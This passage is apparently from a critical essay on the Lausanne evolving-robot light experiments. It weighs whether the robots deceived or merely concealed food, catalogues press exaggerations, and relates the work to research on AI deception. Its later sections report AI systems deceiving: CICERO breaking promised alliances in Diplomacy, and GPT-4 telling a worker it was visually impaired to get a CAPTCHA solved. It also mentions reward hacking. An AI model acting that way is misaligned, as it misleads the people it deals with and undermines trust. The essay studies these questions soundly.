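| Two-signal populations | 0.168 | 0.140 |

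Wischmann and colleagues conclude that communication involves a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. The article does not explain what made the second signal robust, but mismatched colours may be part of the reason. If one population marks food with blue and its rival uses blue to mean "no food here", the first population's robots will follow the rival's lights to empty floor. Results broken down by colour would have tested this, but the article does not give them.

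This is the only experiment in the series in which separate populations competed in the same arena. The contests took place after evolution had ended, so they don't support the idea that rivalry between colonies led robots to evolve misleading signals. The robots had not met a rival population before, and their results against one did not affect whether they reproduced. If one population's lights misled another's robots, they did so by accident.

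### Independent tests of the same claim

Three simulation studies by other researchers bear on whether foragers that compete as individuals hide food from each other, but none reproduces the Lausanne arena.

*Emergence of Swarming Behavior* (2016) describes foraging agents that evolved to signal and to move in clusters. Signalling used energy. When the experimenters silenced five randomly chosen agents without otherwise changing how they behaved, the silent agents gradually took over the population and the clustering disappeared. As in the Lausanne experiments, silent foragers benefited from others' signals and outcompeted the signallers. But these agents gained by saving energy, whereas the dark robots in Lausanne gained by keeping competitors from taking a place at the food.

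*Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (2011) describes a model of 512 foragers in which signalling persisted. Foragers were selected individually by how much food they found, minus a penalty for signalling. When the population began with eight signallers, their number stabilised under a range of conditions, but signalling could not become established if the initial number was below a small critical threshold.

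This limits how far the Lausanne result extends, since individual-level selection does not always eliminate food signals, even when signalling carries a penalty. The environments may account for the difference. In Lausanne the food stayed in one place and had too little room around it for the whole colony, so other robots nearby could only hurt one that was already feeding. Where food moves or is hard to track, a forager may gain from having others nearby searching for it too. Making the Lausanne food source large enough for all ten robots, or moving it during a trial, would test this. If the explanation is right, the dimming near the food should weaken or vanish.

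*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) concerns helping rather than signals, but it varied kinship in the same way. Robots foraged in pairs for 500 generations, with either random partners or clones, in ten simulations of each. Clones evolved to help each other often, and unrelated robots seldom did. Unrelated robots helped even less often than robots unable to see their partners would have by chance. This resembles the way some robots emit less light at the food than elsewhere, though here avoidance of harmful collisions could explain the result, because robots that keep clear of their partners also miss opportunities to help them.

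The closest independent support comes from bacteria. In cultures grown by Popat and colleagues, the bacteria evolved to signal less among unrelated cells and more among relatives. Their signals, like the robots' lights, brought benefits that neighbours could share, though they did not mark food.

### Are evolved robots good models of animals?

Even a successful replication would not settle what the robots can teach us about animals. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) reviews the method from a roboticist's standpoint and concludes that it is a weak model of biological evolution but useful for testing and generating hypotheses. He does not discuss the light experiments, but most of his criticisms apply to them.

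His main objection is that the experimenters practise artificial selection, which he calls "robot husbandry" because, like farmers, they decide what counts as success and who breeds. In Lausanne, the top fifth of the population reproduced and their offspring went to random colonies, which is not how any wild species lives. The objection weakens predictions about how much a particular animal will conceal more than it weakens the comparison between treatments, since the experiment was designed to change the breeding rule and observe the effect.

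Winfield also objects that the robots' environments are sparse. The light arena had one food source and one poison source, with no seasons, predators or lasting relationships. A robot could not recognise a colony-mate that had misled it, let alone avoid it afterwards. Animals that live together for years can do both, so concealment and false signals may be less advantageous among them than among robots that meet for ten one-minute trials.

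Another limitation is that robots evolve only slightly beyond what their designers gave them. Winfield points out that such experiments can improve a backbone but not produce the first one. The Lausanne robots started with a light, a camera and separate inputs for blue, and evolution determined only how they used them.

He adds that most such robots have a very direct link between genes and behaviour. This could matter for the light that remained at the food, which the 2009 study attributed to mutation. When Waibel and colleagues introduced single mutations of moderate effect into robots with a similar controller, 40% of the mutations in one treatment and 44% in another changed performance by more than a quarter. If mutations usually do less damage in animals, selection may remove more of a disadvantageous signal in them than it did in the robots.

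In the token experiments, Waibel and colleagues evolved their robots in simulation and only afterwards transferred the controllers to real ones. One of the strengths Winfield lists therefore does not apply, since he describes these experiments as using ten physical robots, whose small differences in motors and sensors make the model richer. The light experiments followed the same order, so the gap between simulation and reality, which Winfield counts among the method's weaknesses, affects both.

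Mitri had answered some of these objections in advance in the fifth chapter of her thesis. She and her colleagues later published an article on the same subject, *Using Robots to Understand Social Behavior* (online 2012, print 2013). She arranges methods on a scale from mathematical models, which leave out individuals and their surroundings, to fieldwork, which includes everything but gives the researcher little control. Robots lie in between. They are easier to manipulate than animals and require fewer assumptions about the environment than abstract models.

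Her best argument is that bodies produce effects nobody thought to include. She cites two studies of how cockroaches gather, one using real robots and the other using software agents. The robot study predicted the insects' behaviour more accurately because robots could hide behind objects and each other. In another experiment, ant-like robots foraged less efficiently once their group grew beyond a certain size, because they got in each other's way. The researchers had not set out to study group size, but they suggested that crowding might also limit the size of insect colonies. Mitri counts her own 2009 result as another such effect, since the first information about food came from lit robots crowding around it.

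Mitri concedes that a surprising outcome may be an artifact of the robots, with no parallel in nature. Her own robots also evolved in a simulator, which weakens the argument from surprise, because a simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in. The light experiments may need only bodies that take up room, a limited number of places at the food, and lights that others can see from a distance. A much simpler program with these features might produce the same dimming, and if it did, doubts about the accuracy of the simulated s-bot would matter less.

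Mitri and Winfield also differ on how researchers should use robots. Mitri sorts studies by whether they test an established theory, explore a general question or fill a gap in the evidence. She classes as exploratory about 72% of the studies that used real or simulated robots but no live animals. Winfield recommends designing each experiment around a hypothesis and working with biologists from the start. The light experiments largely meet that standard. Keller is a biologist, and the 2007 and 2011 studies tested predictions that theorists had already made about kinship and the level of selection. But the idea that weak selection explains why animals' signals vary so much came out of the 2009 results, and biologists would have to test it in animals.

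## Whether the robots deceived one another

In 2007 Floreano and colleagues used the word "deceptive" four times to describe what the unrelated robots had evolved. Mitri and colleagues, from the same laboratory, did not use it in their 2009 article. They put "information suppression" in the title and wrote that selection led the robots to conceal where the food was. The word "deception" appears only in the titles of two works they cite.

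The change is clearest in the thesis that Mitri submitted a month after that article came out. In one chapter she reuses the 2007 text but removes the word "deceptive" throughout. "A deceptive signaling strategy" became "a signaling strategy". The 2007 text described light far from the food as having evolved "as a deceptive strategy", while the thesis describes it as having evolved to decrease competition. In the discussion, "deceptive signaling" became communication that lowers the receivers' performance. The data are the same in both versions. She writes in the introduction that this treatment produced what looks like deceptive communication, but that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and instead concealed information by emitting less light.

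The team kept to the new wording. In the 2011 paper, Mitri and colleagues call the unrelated robots' signals "unreliable", and Mitri writes of suppressed cues in her online summary. Others still used the old word. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, for example, is about the study in which the team had stopped using it.

Whether the change was right depends on what "deceive" means. It can mean that a signal leaves its receivers worse off, that it gives them false information, or that the sender intends them to believe something false. The evidence differs for each meaning.

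### Were the receivers worse off?

Biologists usually define deception by its effects, so that the term can apply to animals whose thoughts nobody can know. In her introduction, Mitri counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver would have been better off not perceiving it. She calls a signal unreliable if the receiver does worse than it would with a random signal, one that selection has not shaped. Her examples of unreliable signals are bluffing, mimicry and camouflage.

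The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose robots score 100 if they cannot see blue light, and 110 if they can see it and it comes on at random. If they score 104 with the light signals that evolve, those signals are unreliable but not deceptive, because seeing them still helps. If they score 96, the signals are both unreliable and deceptive.

Each of the three Lausanne studies had a different control, so each bears on a different part of these definitions:

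| Study | What the control removed | Unrelated robots compared with the control | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | all blue light | lower scores | whether having lights at all harms a colony |
| 2009 | the evolution of light emission | less information about the food | whether selection made the light less useful than random light |
| 2011 | the ability to see blue light | lower scores and less reliable light | whether seeing the light harms a population |

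The 2009 control is the right one for testing unreliability, and the robots' signals were fairly clearly unreliable, because the information they provided fell below the level that random light provides and stayed there. The definition of deception is about performance, though, and Mitri plots the scores from the two experiments without testing the difference between them.

The 2011 control is the best comparison for judging deception, because the blind robots foraged among lit robots and differed from the sighted ones only in not perceiving the light. The sighted robots scored significantly lower. If "worse off" means that a population that sees the light does worse than one that does not, the unrelated robots were worse off and the 2007 wording is defensible.

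The blind and sighted populations evolved separately for 500 generations, so comparing them shows how sight affected a whole population, but not whether a single blind robot would outscore the sighted robots around it. Mitri's glossary is closer to the second comparison, since it compares receivers with "other individuals that do not receive the signal". The nearest evidence is that robots indifferent to light scored about the same as those slightly attracted to it, which suggests that an individual lost little or nothing by following the light. A more direct test would be to blind one robot in each evolved colony and see whether its score rose.

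Both findings can be true, because a population can be worse off with an ability that no member would gain by giving up. The eight weights connecting a robot's blue inputs to its tracks take up 64 bits of the genome. At the usual mutation rate of 1% per bit, 47% of offspring have at least one of these bits flipped (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Such mutations can harm only robots that see blue light, so populations that see it could score lower even if no light ever misled a robot.

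Mitri's glossary also requires, as the introduction does not, that a deceptive signal evolved *because of* its negative effect on receivers. Final scores cannot establish this because it is a claim about history. The 2009 record is more useful, since it shows that light emission fell across the arena, most of all near the food. Selection favoured darkness at the food because of its effect on other robots, which is close to the glossary's definition of an unreliable signal. The light left on the open floor had not evolved for any effect on others, so it was still a cue by the team's own definitions, and "deceptive signal" is an awkward name for it.

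### Did the light point the wrong way?

William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, whose 2005 book on animal signals the Lausanne team cites, define deception as requiring a falsehood but no intention. On their account, deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not true. A great tit's false alarm call meets this definition, because other birds flee as if there were a predator and the caller gets the food.

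A robot that lights up on the open floor can look deceptive, because it may draw another robot towards it as if there were food there. But the definition of deception also requires a benefit to the signaller, and nobody compared the scores of robots that lit up on the open floor with those of robots that did not. Mitri writes in her concluding chapter that selection led robots to reduce light at the food "and instead produce signals in other areas", which sounds like decoys, but her data show less light in the other areas too.

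The more important question is where the light pointed on average. The finding that robots lit up less at the food than elsewhere does not answer it, because that finding is about how often a single robot is lit in a given place. A searching robot responds to the total light from each direction, which also depends on how many robots are there, and robots crowd onto the paper at the food, which covers 2.4% of the floor.

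A rough calculation shows how much this matters. When Mitri grouped the unrelated robots by their response to light, the best-scoring group averaged 0.29, which means that its robots spent at least 29% of the trial at the food. Robots were lit for about 13% of their time there. Now take the extreme case in which they keep their lights on without a break everywhere else. The light per unit of floor is then

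at the food: 0.29 × 0.13 / 0.024 = 1.6

elsewhere: 0.71 × 1 / 0.976 = 0.7

The food would still be about twice as bright as the rest of the arena. In reality the robots elsewhere were dark much of the time, so the contrast was greater. The calculation ignores distance, and a lit robot close by fills more of a camera image than a group at the far end of the arena. It also averages over the whole trial, including the first seconds, when no robot has reached the food and light on the open floor doesn't show where it is. Still, nearby lights in random directions only make the food harder to locate. To make light point away from the food, robots would have to gather and light up on the opposite side of the arena, near the poison, where they lose points for every step they stay.

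The robots' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Their attraction to blue light was still significantly above zero at generation 500, more than 460 generations after its peak. Random genomes are as likely to make a robot retreat from light as approach it, so mutation alone pulls the average response towards zero. With each bit flipping at a rate of 0.01, the average value of an inherited weight shrinks by 2% per generation and halves in about 34 generations. Selection must therefore have been maintaining the attraction, which would happen only if robots that approached the light tended to find food slightly sooner.

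The best reason to call the robots' behavior "concealment" rather than "lying" is that the feeding robots made their light a less useful clue to the location of food, and the other robots kept using the information that remained. John Maynard Smith and David Harper point out in their 2003 book on animal signals that the information in a signal need not always be correct, but must be correct often enough for selection to keep receivers responding. The robots' light only just met that condition.

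### What the information indices cannot show

It would be natural to look for the answer in the indices *I* and *R*, since the team calls one of them a measure of reliability. Neither can separate honest light from dishonest light, because the entropy formula ignores the order of the four proportions that go into it:

| Where the food lies, from brightest to dimmest quadrant | Index | Best response |
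|---|---|---|
| 52%, 16%, 16%, 16% | 0.12 | approach the light |
| 16%, 16%, 16%, 52% | 0.12 | move away from the light |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | approach the light |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1 | move away from the light |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | ignore the light |

In the fourth row every light leads away from the food, and the index gives it the highest possible score. Mitri notes in a caption that the maximum occurs whenever any one of the four columns reaches a frequency of 1. The score makes sense for a receiver that can evolve, because light that always leads away from the food is as good a guide as light that always leads towards it, once the robots evolve to avoid the light. That takes only a change of sign in the controller's weights on blue light, and the clones that marked the poison evolved this aversion.

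Consistent lying is therefore hard to sustain in this arena. If the robots had reliably lit up in the wrong place, selection would have favoured those that did the opposite of what the light suggested, and those signals would have helped them find the food. False signals can keep working only if receivers cannot tell them from true ones, as when a few are mixed in with many true signals.

The unrelated robots' low values of *I* and *R* rule out consistent lying. But the values fit equally well whether the robots stayed dark at the food or produced a mixture of lights at the food and misleading lights elsewhere that cancelled out. The emission record favours the first explanation.

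The indices would have been more informative with a sign. Subtracting 25% from the share of steps in which the food lies in the brightest quadrant gives +27 points in the first row of the table and −9 in the second. Mitri's thesis shows the four proportions in order only for colonies of clones, where nobody doubts which way the light pointed.

### Did the robots intend to mislead?

On a standard philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The robots don't meet this definition as either senders or receivers. A receiving robot has no belief about where the food is, only a sum of weighted inputs that turns its tracks. A sending robot has 33 weights, no inner layer of processing, and a memory of the floor that fades within seconds.

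A robot with a strong negative weight on its food input goes dark when it reaches the food, and it would do the same if it were alone in the arena. Other robots can affect its light only through the blue they emit, and its camera cannot detect a dark robot except where one blocks the red glow. An animal that calls when alone and keeps quiet when rivals are near would be a much better candidate for intentional deception, although even that behaviour can arise from a simple rule.

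Evolution did not supply the purpose to deceive that the robots lacked. Dark robots left more offspring because they kept their places at the food, and nothing in the system represented what other robots would do.

### The best case for "deceptive"

Some evidence still supports the 2007 wording. In all 20 replicates the robots tended to light up away from the food, in 17 of them they tended to approach light anyway, and colonies did worse with lights than without. The 2011 experiments found the same disadvantage with a better control. Someone who saw only these results would reasonably conclude that the robots were misleading each other.

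The 2009 results explain the pattern of light and the robots' attraction to it without misleading signals, and mutations in the blue inputs may account for part of the lower scores. A good test would be to block only the light on the open floor in evolved colonies. If that light was misleading robots, scores should rise. Wischmann's team later blocked lights by colour and place in its own experiments, so the method was feasible for the laboratory.

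Another defence is that the robots were hiding information, but that hiding is a kind of deception. Some biologists use the word this way. The 2009 article's example of birds hiding a food source comes from a study of ravens by Thomas Bugnyar and Kurt Kotrschal, who ask in their title whether the behaviour is "tactical" deception. Mitri compares the robots with animals that do not call when they find food, citing, among other works, Marc Hauser's 1992 study of rhesus monkeys, which has "Costs of deception" in its title.

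If hiding counts as deception, the robots were deceptive, but so is a mouse that avoids dry leaves when an owl is near. This broad definition also covers two behaviors that were distinguishable in the experiments, emitting less light where it helps rivals and emitting more where it misleads them. The 2009 data support the first and count against the second, so "suppression" is the more precise term.

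The word "deception" comes closest to fitting generations 16 to 36, when the robots' attraction to light was still rising although the light had begun to carry less information. Robots that turned off their lights at the food then benefited from their rivals' attraction to light, which had evolved when light was a better guide, though following it still helped those rivals.

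## How the press and writers on AI deception have used the results

Floreano and colleagues used the word "deceptive" in the summary of their 2007 paper. Journalists adopted it and kept using it after the laboratory had stopped, and some went on to describe robots that lie, cheat and die for one another. The researchers explained in the main text of their 2007 and 2009 papers that the robots evolved in a simulator, but they left this out of both summaries. A reporter who read only the summaries could easily picture physical robots competing in a laboratory.

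### Clans, cheats and heroes

*Evolving Robotspeak* (Zimmer, 2007) is one of the earliest and most careful accounts. It covers all four treatments and explains that the robots evolved in a computer simulation. It also gives approximate scores for the colonies without blue lights, which the original paper shows only in a chart. Clones scored about 200 points under colony-level selection and 170 under individual-level selection. Unrelated robots scored about 120 and 160, respectively.

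Some of his claims go further than these results. He writes that kinship had "a big effect", but his evidence is the difference between 160 and 170, which Floreano and colleagues found was not significant. He writes that the deceptive robots performed "disastrously", but a 4.7% difference on a score of 160 is about 8 points. He also describes robots abandoning their food to follow misleading lights, which the team did not report.

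Twelve days later, MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) described clans of robots that share genes and help one another. When outsiders arrive, the clan blinks its lights far from the food to lure them away. The 2007 paper reports no such experiment. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and no two colonies ever shared an arena. The article combines the clones' behaviour in one treatment with the unrelated robots' behaviour in another, which makes the results look like rivalry between groups.

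In later experiments, in 2011, the team put one unrelated robot in a colony with seven clones. These mixed colonies foraged as well as colonies of eight clones. The clones could not have singled out the unrelated robot, because the robots' cameras register only red and blue light and every robot emits the same blue light.

The most repeated version comes from a short item in Discover magazine, *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* (Abrams, 2008). Abrams reports that robots in "three out of four colonies" learned to signal food or poison, and that the fourth "sometimes evolved 'cheater' robots", which used their lights to present the poison as food and then fed without lighting up. Abrams describes other robots as "veritable heroes" that signalled danger and died to save the rest.

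Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* credits Discover but drops its word "sometimes", stating without qualification that the fourth colony "included lying cheats" whose victims went to their "battery-death". On Slashdot, a forum for technology news, garlicnation's post *Robots Learn To Lie* reproduced Gizmodo's version.

These writers mistake a treatment for a colony. Each treatment had 20 replicates of 100 colonies, so the "fourth colony" was 2,000 colonies in every generation. The mistake makes the finding look weaker than it was, because one deceitful colony in four could be a fluke, whereas robots in all 20 replicates of this treatment tended to light up away from the food.

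The cheaters are harder to find in the data. The 2007 paper describes robots lighting up far from the food, but not specifically at the poison. Lighting up at the poison would also lower a robot's own score, because the light is a ring around its body and leaves the poison when the robot does. A robot that stays lit on the poison for five seconds loses 100 points and misses up to 100 more that it could have earned by feeding. It comes out ahead only if this saves it at least ten seconds of feeding time that rivals would otherwise have taken.

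In 2009 Mitri and colleagues found that robots had their lights on more of the time at the poison than at the food. This is probably because selection on signaling at the poison was weak. Good foragers spend almost no time there, so whether their lights are on hardly affects their scores.

The "heroes" in press accounts probably come from the lines of clones that marked the poison. No robot died, since poison only took away points. A robot on the poison lost the same number of points whether it was lit or dark, so warning others did not lower its score. The warning would be a sacrifice only if robots stayed longer to keep signalling, and the 2007 paper does not report how long they stayed. Even then, the robot would not have been at a reproductive disadvantage, because its colony-mates carried the same genome and the experimenters bred whole colonies.

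Floreano is partly responsible for this version. Abrams quotes him comparing the robots to animals that cry out at a predator and get eaten while the others escape, and saying he "never expected to see this in robots".

### Ten robots in a Swiss laboratory

Ed Yong's August 2009 Discover article on that year's study is mostly faithful to the paper. He explains why light at the food became rarer but never vanished, and his percentages are close to the published ones. But he opens with ten robots competing in a Swiss laboratory and never mentions that the study used a simulator. He also describes a third of the robots as "strongly drawn" to the light, although their attraction was strong only compared with a very low average.

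Other outlets repeated his opening. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* also describes ten robots competing in a Swiss laboratory. Discover's *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*, which consists partly of quotations from Yong, Wired and Technology Review, describes robots "in a Swiss lab" evolving into "greedy deception-bots". It also includes Technology Review's accurate description of suppression, in which robots learn to flash less near the food.

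Popular Science (2009), which credits Yong's blog, misreported how the experiment began. The first generation had random genomes, but according to the article, the researchers programmed it to turn on its lights at the food and help the group. This changes the meaning of the experiment, because it implies that the robots started out honest and became dishonest, when there was no initial honest stage.

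Popular Science and the Discover piece also wrongly explain why a third of the robots avoided blue light. The light that robots still emitted was a weak sign of food, and moderate aversion to it made little difference to a robot's score. This fits neither Popular Science's claim that the robots evolved "to actually look for the liars" nor the Discover piece's similar claim that a lit robot must be far from food.

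Most of these headlines use the word "learn", which is wrong in a way that matters when comparing the robots with other machines. A robot's weights were the same in its tenth trial as in its first, and a robot that went dark at the food had done so from its first visit. The behavior changed across generations, because the experimenters copied some genomes and not others.

The smaller slips include these:

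| Account | What it reports | What the papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmer | related robots bred only within their own colony | the experimenters paired parents at random from the 200 selected robots |
| MIT Technology Review | lives of two minutes | ten trials of one minute each |
| Abrams | food charged the robots' batteries and poison drained them | robots gained or lost points |
| Gizmodo | 50 generations of selection | 500 generations |
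| Popular Science | 1,000 robots in 10 groups | 1,000 robots in 100 groups |

Popular Science later corrected its article, but only to move Lausanne out of France.

Some writers did not exaggerate the results. Zyga, writing two weeks after the 2009 paper appeared online, described the experiment as a computer simulation and did not use the word "lie". In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, an IEEE Spectrum piece about an essay by Floreano and Keller, the writer dismissed the "blogosphere claptrap" that words such as "evolution" and "predator" provoke when the subject is robots.

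### The experiments in research on AI

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about evolving programs that surprised the people running them. It cites both the 2007 and the 2009 paper. Keller and Mitri are among the co-authors, so its account of the robots presumably comes from people who worked on the experiments.

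The account by Lehman and colleagues differs from the papers in places. They write that once robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to signal at the poison instead, which recalls Abrams's cheaters. Citing a personal communication, they also report that some robots lit up after finding food but then drove behind the food source, where others could not see the light. Neither paper contains this story.

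The story is plausible because the food stands near a corner of the arena, so if the source blocks light, a robot on the corner side is hidden from most of the floor. But Lehman and colleagues do not report how many robots did this or whether they scored better for it. Robots mostly arrive from the open side, so latecomers may end up behind the food because the near side is full. The hiding would then be a by-product of crowding, much as the light at the food was at first.

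The collection's direct link to AI safety comes from anecdotes other than the light experiments. Lehman and colleagues connect those anecdotes to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. They class the Lausanne robots' behavior as a valid solution that nobody expected. That seems right, because the robots earned their points by feeding, as the experimenters intended. But rewarding individuals would have been the wrong choice for someone who wanted productive colonies. Floreano and colleagues drew a similar practical lesson in 2007, when they suggested that evolutionary biology could help engineers design cooperative groups of robots.

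*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive, uses a different anecdote from the same collection. Its summary lists four systems built for particular tasks. CICERO, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, made alliances it planned to break. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, feinted attacks. The poker program Pluribus bluffed. The fourth example, from Lehman and colleagues, is a population of digital organisms that "played dead" during a test meant to remove fast replicators. The list does not include the Lausanne robots, although they are at least as well documented as the organisms.

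The experiments therefore serve mostly as illustrations in this debate. Their data support, to different degrees, the general claims that AI deception needs neither intent nor language, that it can arise without anyone programming it, and that competition selects for it.

### Deception without intent or language

Park and colleagues define deception by a pattern of behaviour, because it is hard to say whether an AI system has beliefs and desires. In their definition, a system deceives when it regularly produces false beliefs in others while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a later survey, also avoids starting from human intentions. It takes its formal definition from signalling theory, the body of work on animal communication to which the Lausanne experiments belong.

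The robots had no intentions, yet they came to withhold information from their rivals, which supports the idea that deception doesn't require intent. Biologists already had examples of this, such as the camouflaged moth. The robots add a case whose inner workings are fully known, so no one can suspect a plan, as someone always can with a raven or an ape.

However, the robots did not deceive one another by Park and colleagues' definition, which requires the deceived party, but not the deceiver, to have beliefs. A human victim meets this requirement, but the robots had no beliefs and so could not hold false ones.

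Searcy and Nowicki's biological definition of deception does not require beliefs, but the robots do not clearly meet it either, since the evidence suggests hiding rather than misdirection. The experiments therefore show that concealment does not require intent or language, but they are poor evidence that the same is true of lying.

### Behaviour that nobody programmed

The claim holds to the extent that the robots went dark at the food without being programmed to, and did so consistently across 20 independent replicates. The experimenters gave the light no meaning and started from random genomes.

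But the researchers had supplied most of what the behaviour required, and changing one weight could be enough to make a robot switch off its light at the food. They also built an arena with too few places to feed and chose a breeding rule that rewarded robots for outscoring their neighbours.

Before describing the experiment with evolving lights, Mitri and colleagues write that selection should favour robots that conceal where the food is. They call it "somewhat surprising" that the concealment was incomplete. But Technology Review reported that the team had not expected such sophistication, and later headlines treated the concealment itself as the discovery.

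Some AI systems provide stronger evidence for the claim, because their developers tried to prevent deception. Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of its data and presented it as largely honest. But Park and colleagues found in the game records that CICERO promised to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack England. The Lausanne team took no steps to keep its robots' signals informative, so its experiments cannot show whether such steps would have worked.

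Other researchers have set out to build deceptive systems. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) cites work from 2017 on deceptive path-planning and from 2021 on a planning-based model of strategic deception. This work addresses a separate question because its designers intended the deception.

### What competition selects for

The experiments provide their best evidence about the effects of competition, because the researchers varied who competed with whom and kept the arena and robots the same. Robots evolved to hide the food in only one of the four treatments. Park and colleagues similarly observe that deception tends to emerge in AI systems trained to win competitive games, and they suggest choosing collaborative games instead.

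Robots evolved to hide the food only when the robots their light would help were both unrelated to them and their direct competitors. Competition was equally severe in all four treatments, since a fifth of the candidates bred each time, so "competition selects for deception" is too broad a summary.

This result is more useful to someone designing a group of AI agents than a general warning about competition. It suggests that scoring a team as a whole can favour honest signals within the team even if teams compete fiercely. It does not suggest that the team will be honest with outsiders, since none were present while the robots evolved.

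The Lausanne data are also evidence against the view that the right incentives make deception certain. According to *AI Deception*, systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Every robot in the fourth treatment had the means and the incentive to keep its light off at the food, yet after 500 generations more than a third of them still lit up there at least some of the time. The robots are far simpler than the systems the survey covers, so this result does not refute the claim, but it does show that a real and constant incentive can be too weak to remove a behaviour from a population.

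### Thirty weights and billions

Language models differ from the robots in several ways that matter more than size, including how their behavior develops. The Lausanne experimenters changed genomes at random and kept those with high scores, but the scores depended heavily on luck, so selection could not remove every lit robot. Developers train a language model by adjusting all its weights in small steps, each calculated to improve its output. Such training could respond to a slight advantage that random mutation and selection would miss, so the fact that some robots still lit up near food is no guide to how much honesty would persist in a trained model.

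Chatbots also lack the robots' usual reason for hiding information. A feeding robot lost points by informing others because they crowded it away from the food, but a chatbot does not usually compete with its user in this way. Park and colleagues trace much of the misleading output of language models to other pressures, such as imitating human text that contains falsehoods, or producing answers that human raters find convincing. The Lausanne results do not bear on either. They are more relevant to systems that bargain, bid or play against others, where telling a rival something true can mean losing.

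The robots also had no model of whoever received the signal. Park and colleagues describe systems that do respond to the particular person they are dealing with. When GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, it told a worker that it was a human with a vision disability, after reasoning explicitly that it should deceive him. The robots could not have done this in any version of the light experiments, because they had nowhere to store a fact about another robot.

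The receiving robots could also evolve, and the pressure to hide weakened as they became less attracted to the light. People who read a chatbot's answers can become more sceptical too, but by learning rather than evolving. If developers update a model faster than its users adjust, the model and its users may never reach the kind of balance that the robots did.

Writers no longer need the robots as evidence that AI systems can deceive. Park and colleagues had more than a dozen systems to discuss in 2023, and the 2025 survey describes deception as an empirically demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents. The current difficulty is deciding which cases count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they would need to test any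 detector.

The robots show that labels such as "honest" can be in doubt even when every weight can be inspected. Park and colleagues call a model honest when its output matches its internal representation of the world. A robot's only internal record of the food is the input from its floor sensor, and one could check whether its light agrees with that input. But the light had no agreed meaning, which this check requires, since blue light marked the food in some populations of clones and the poison in others.
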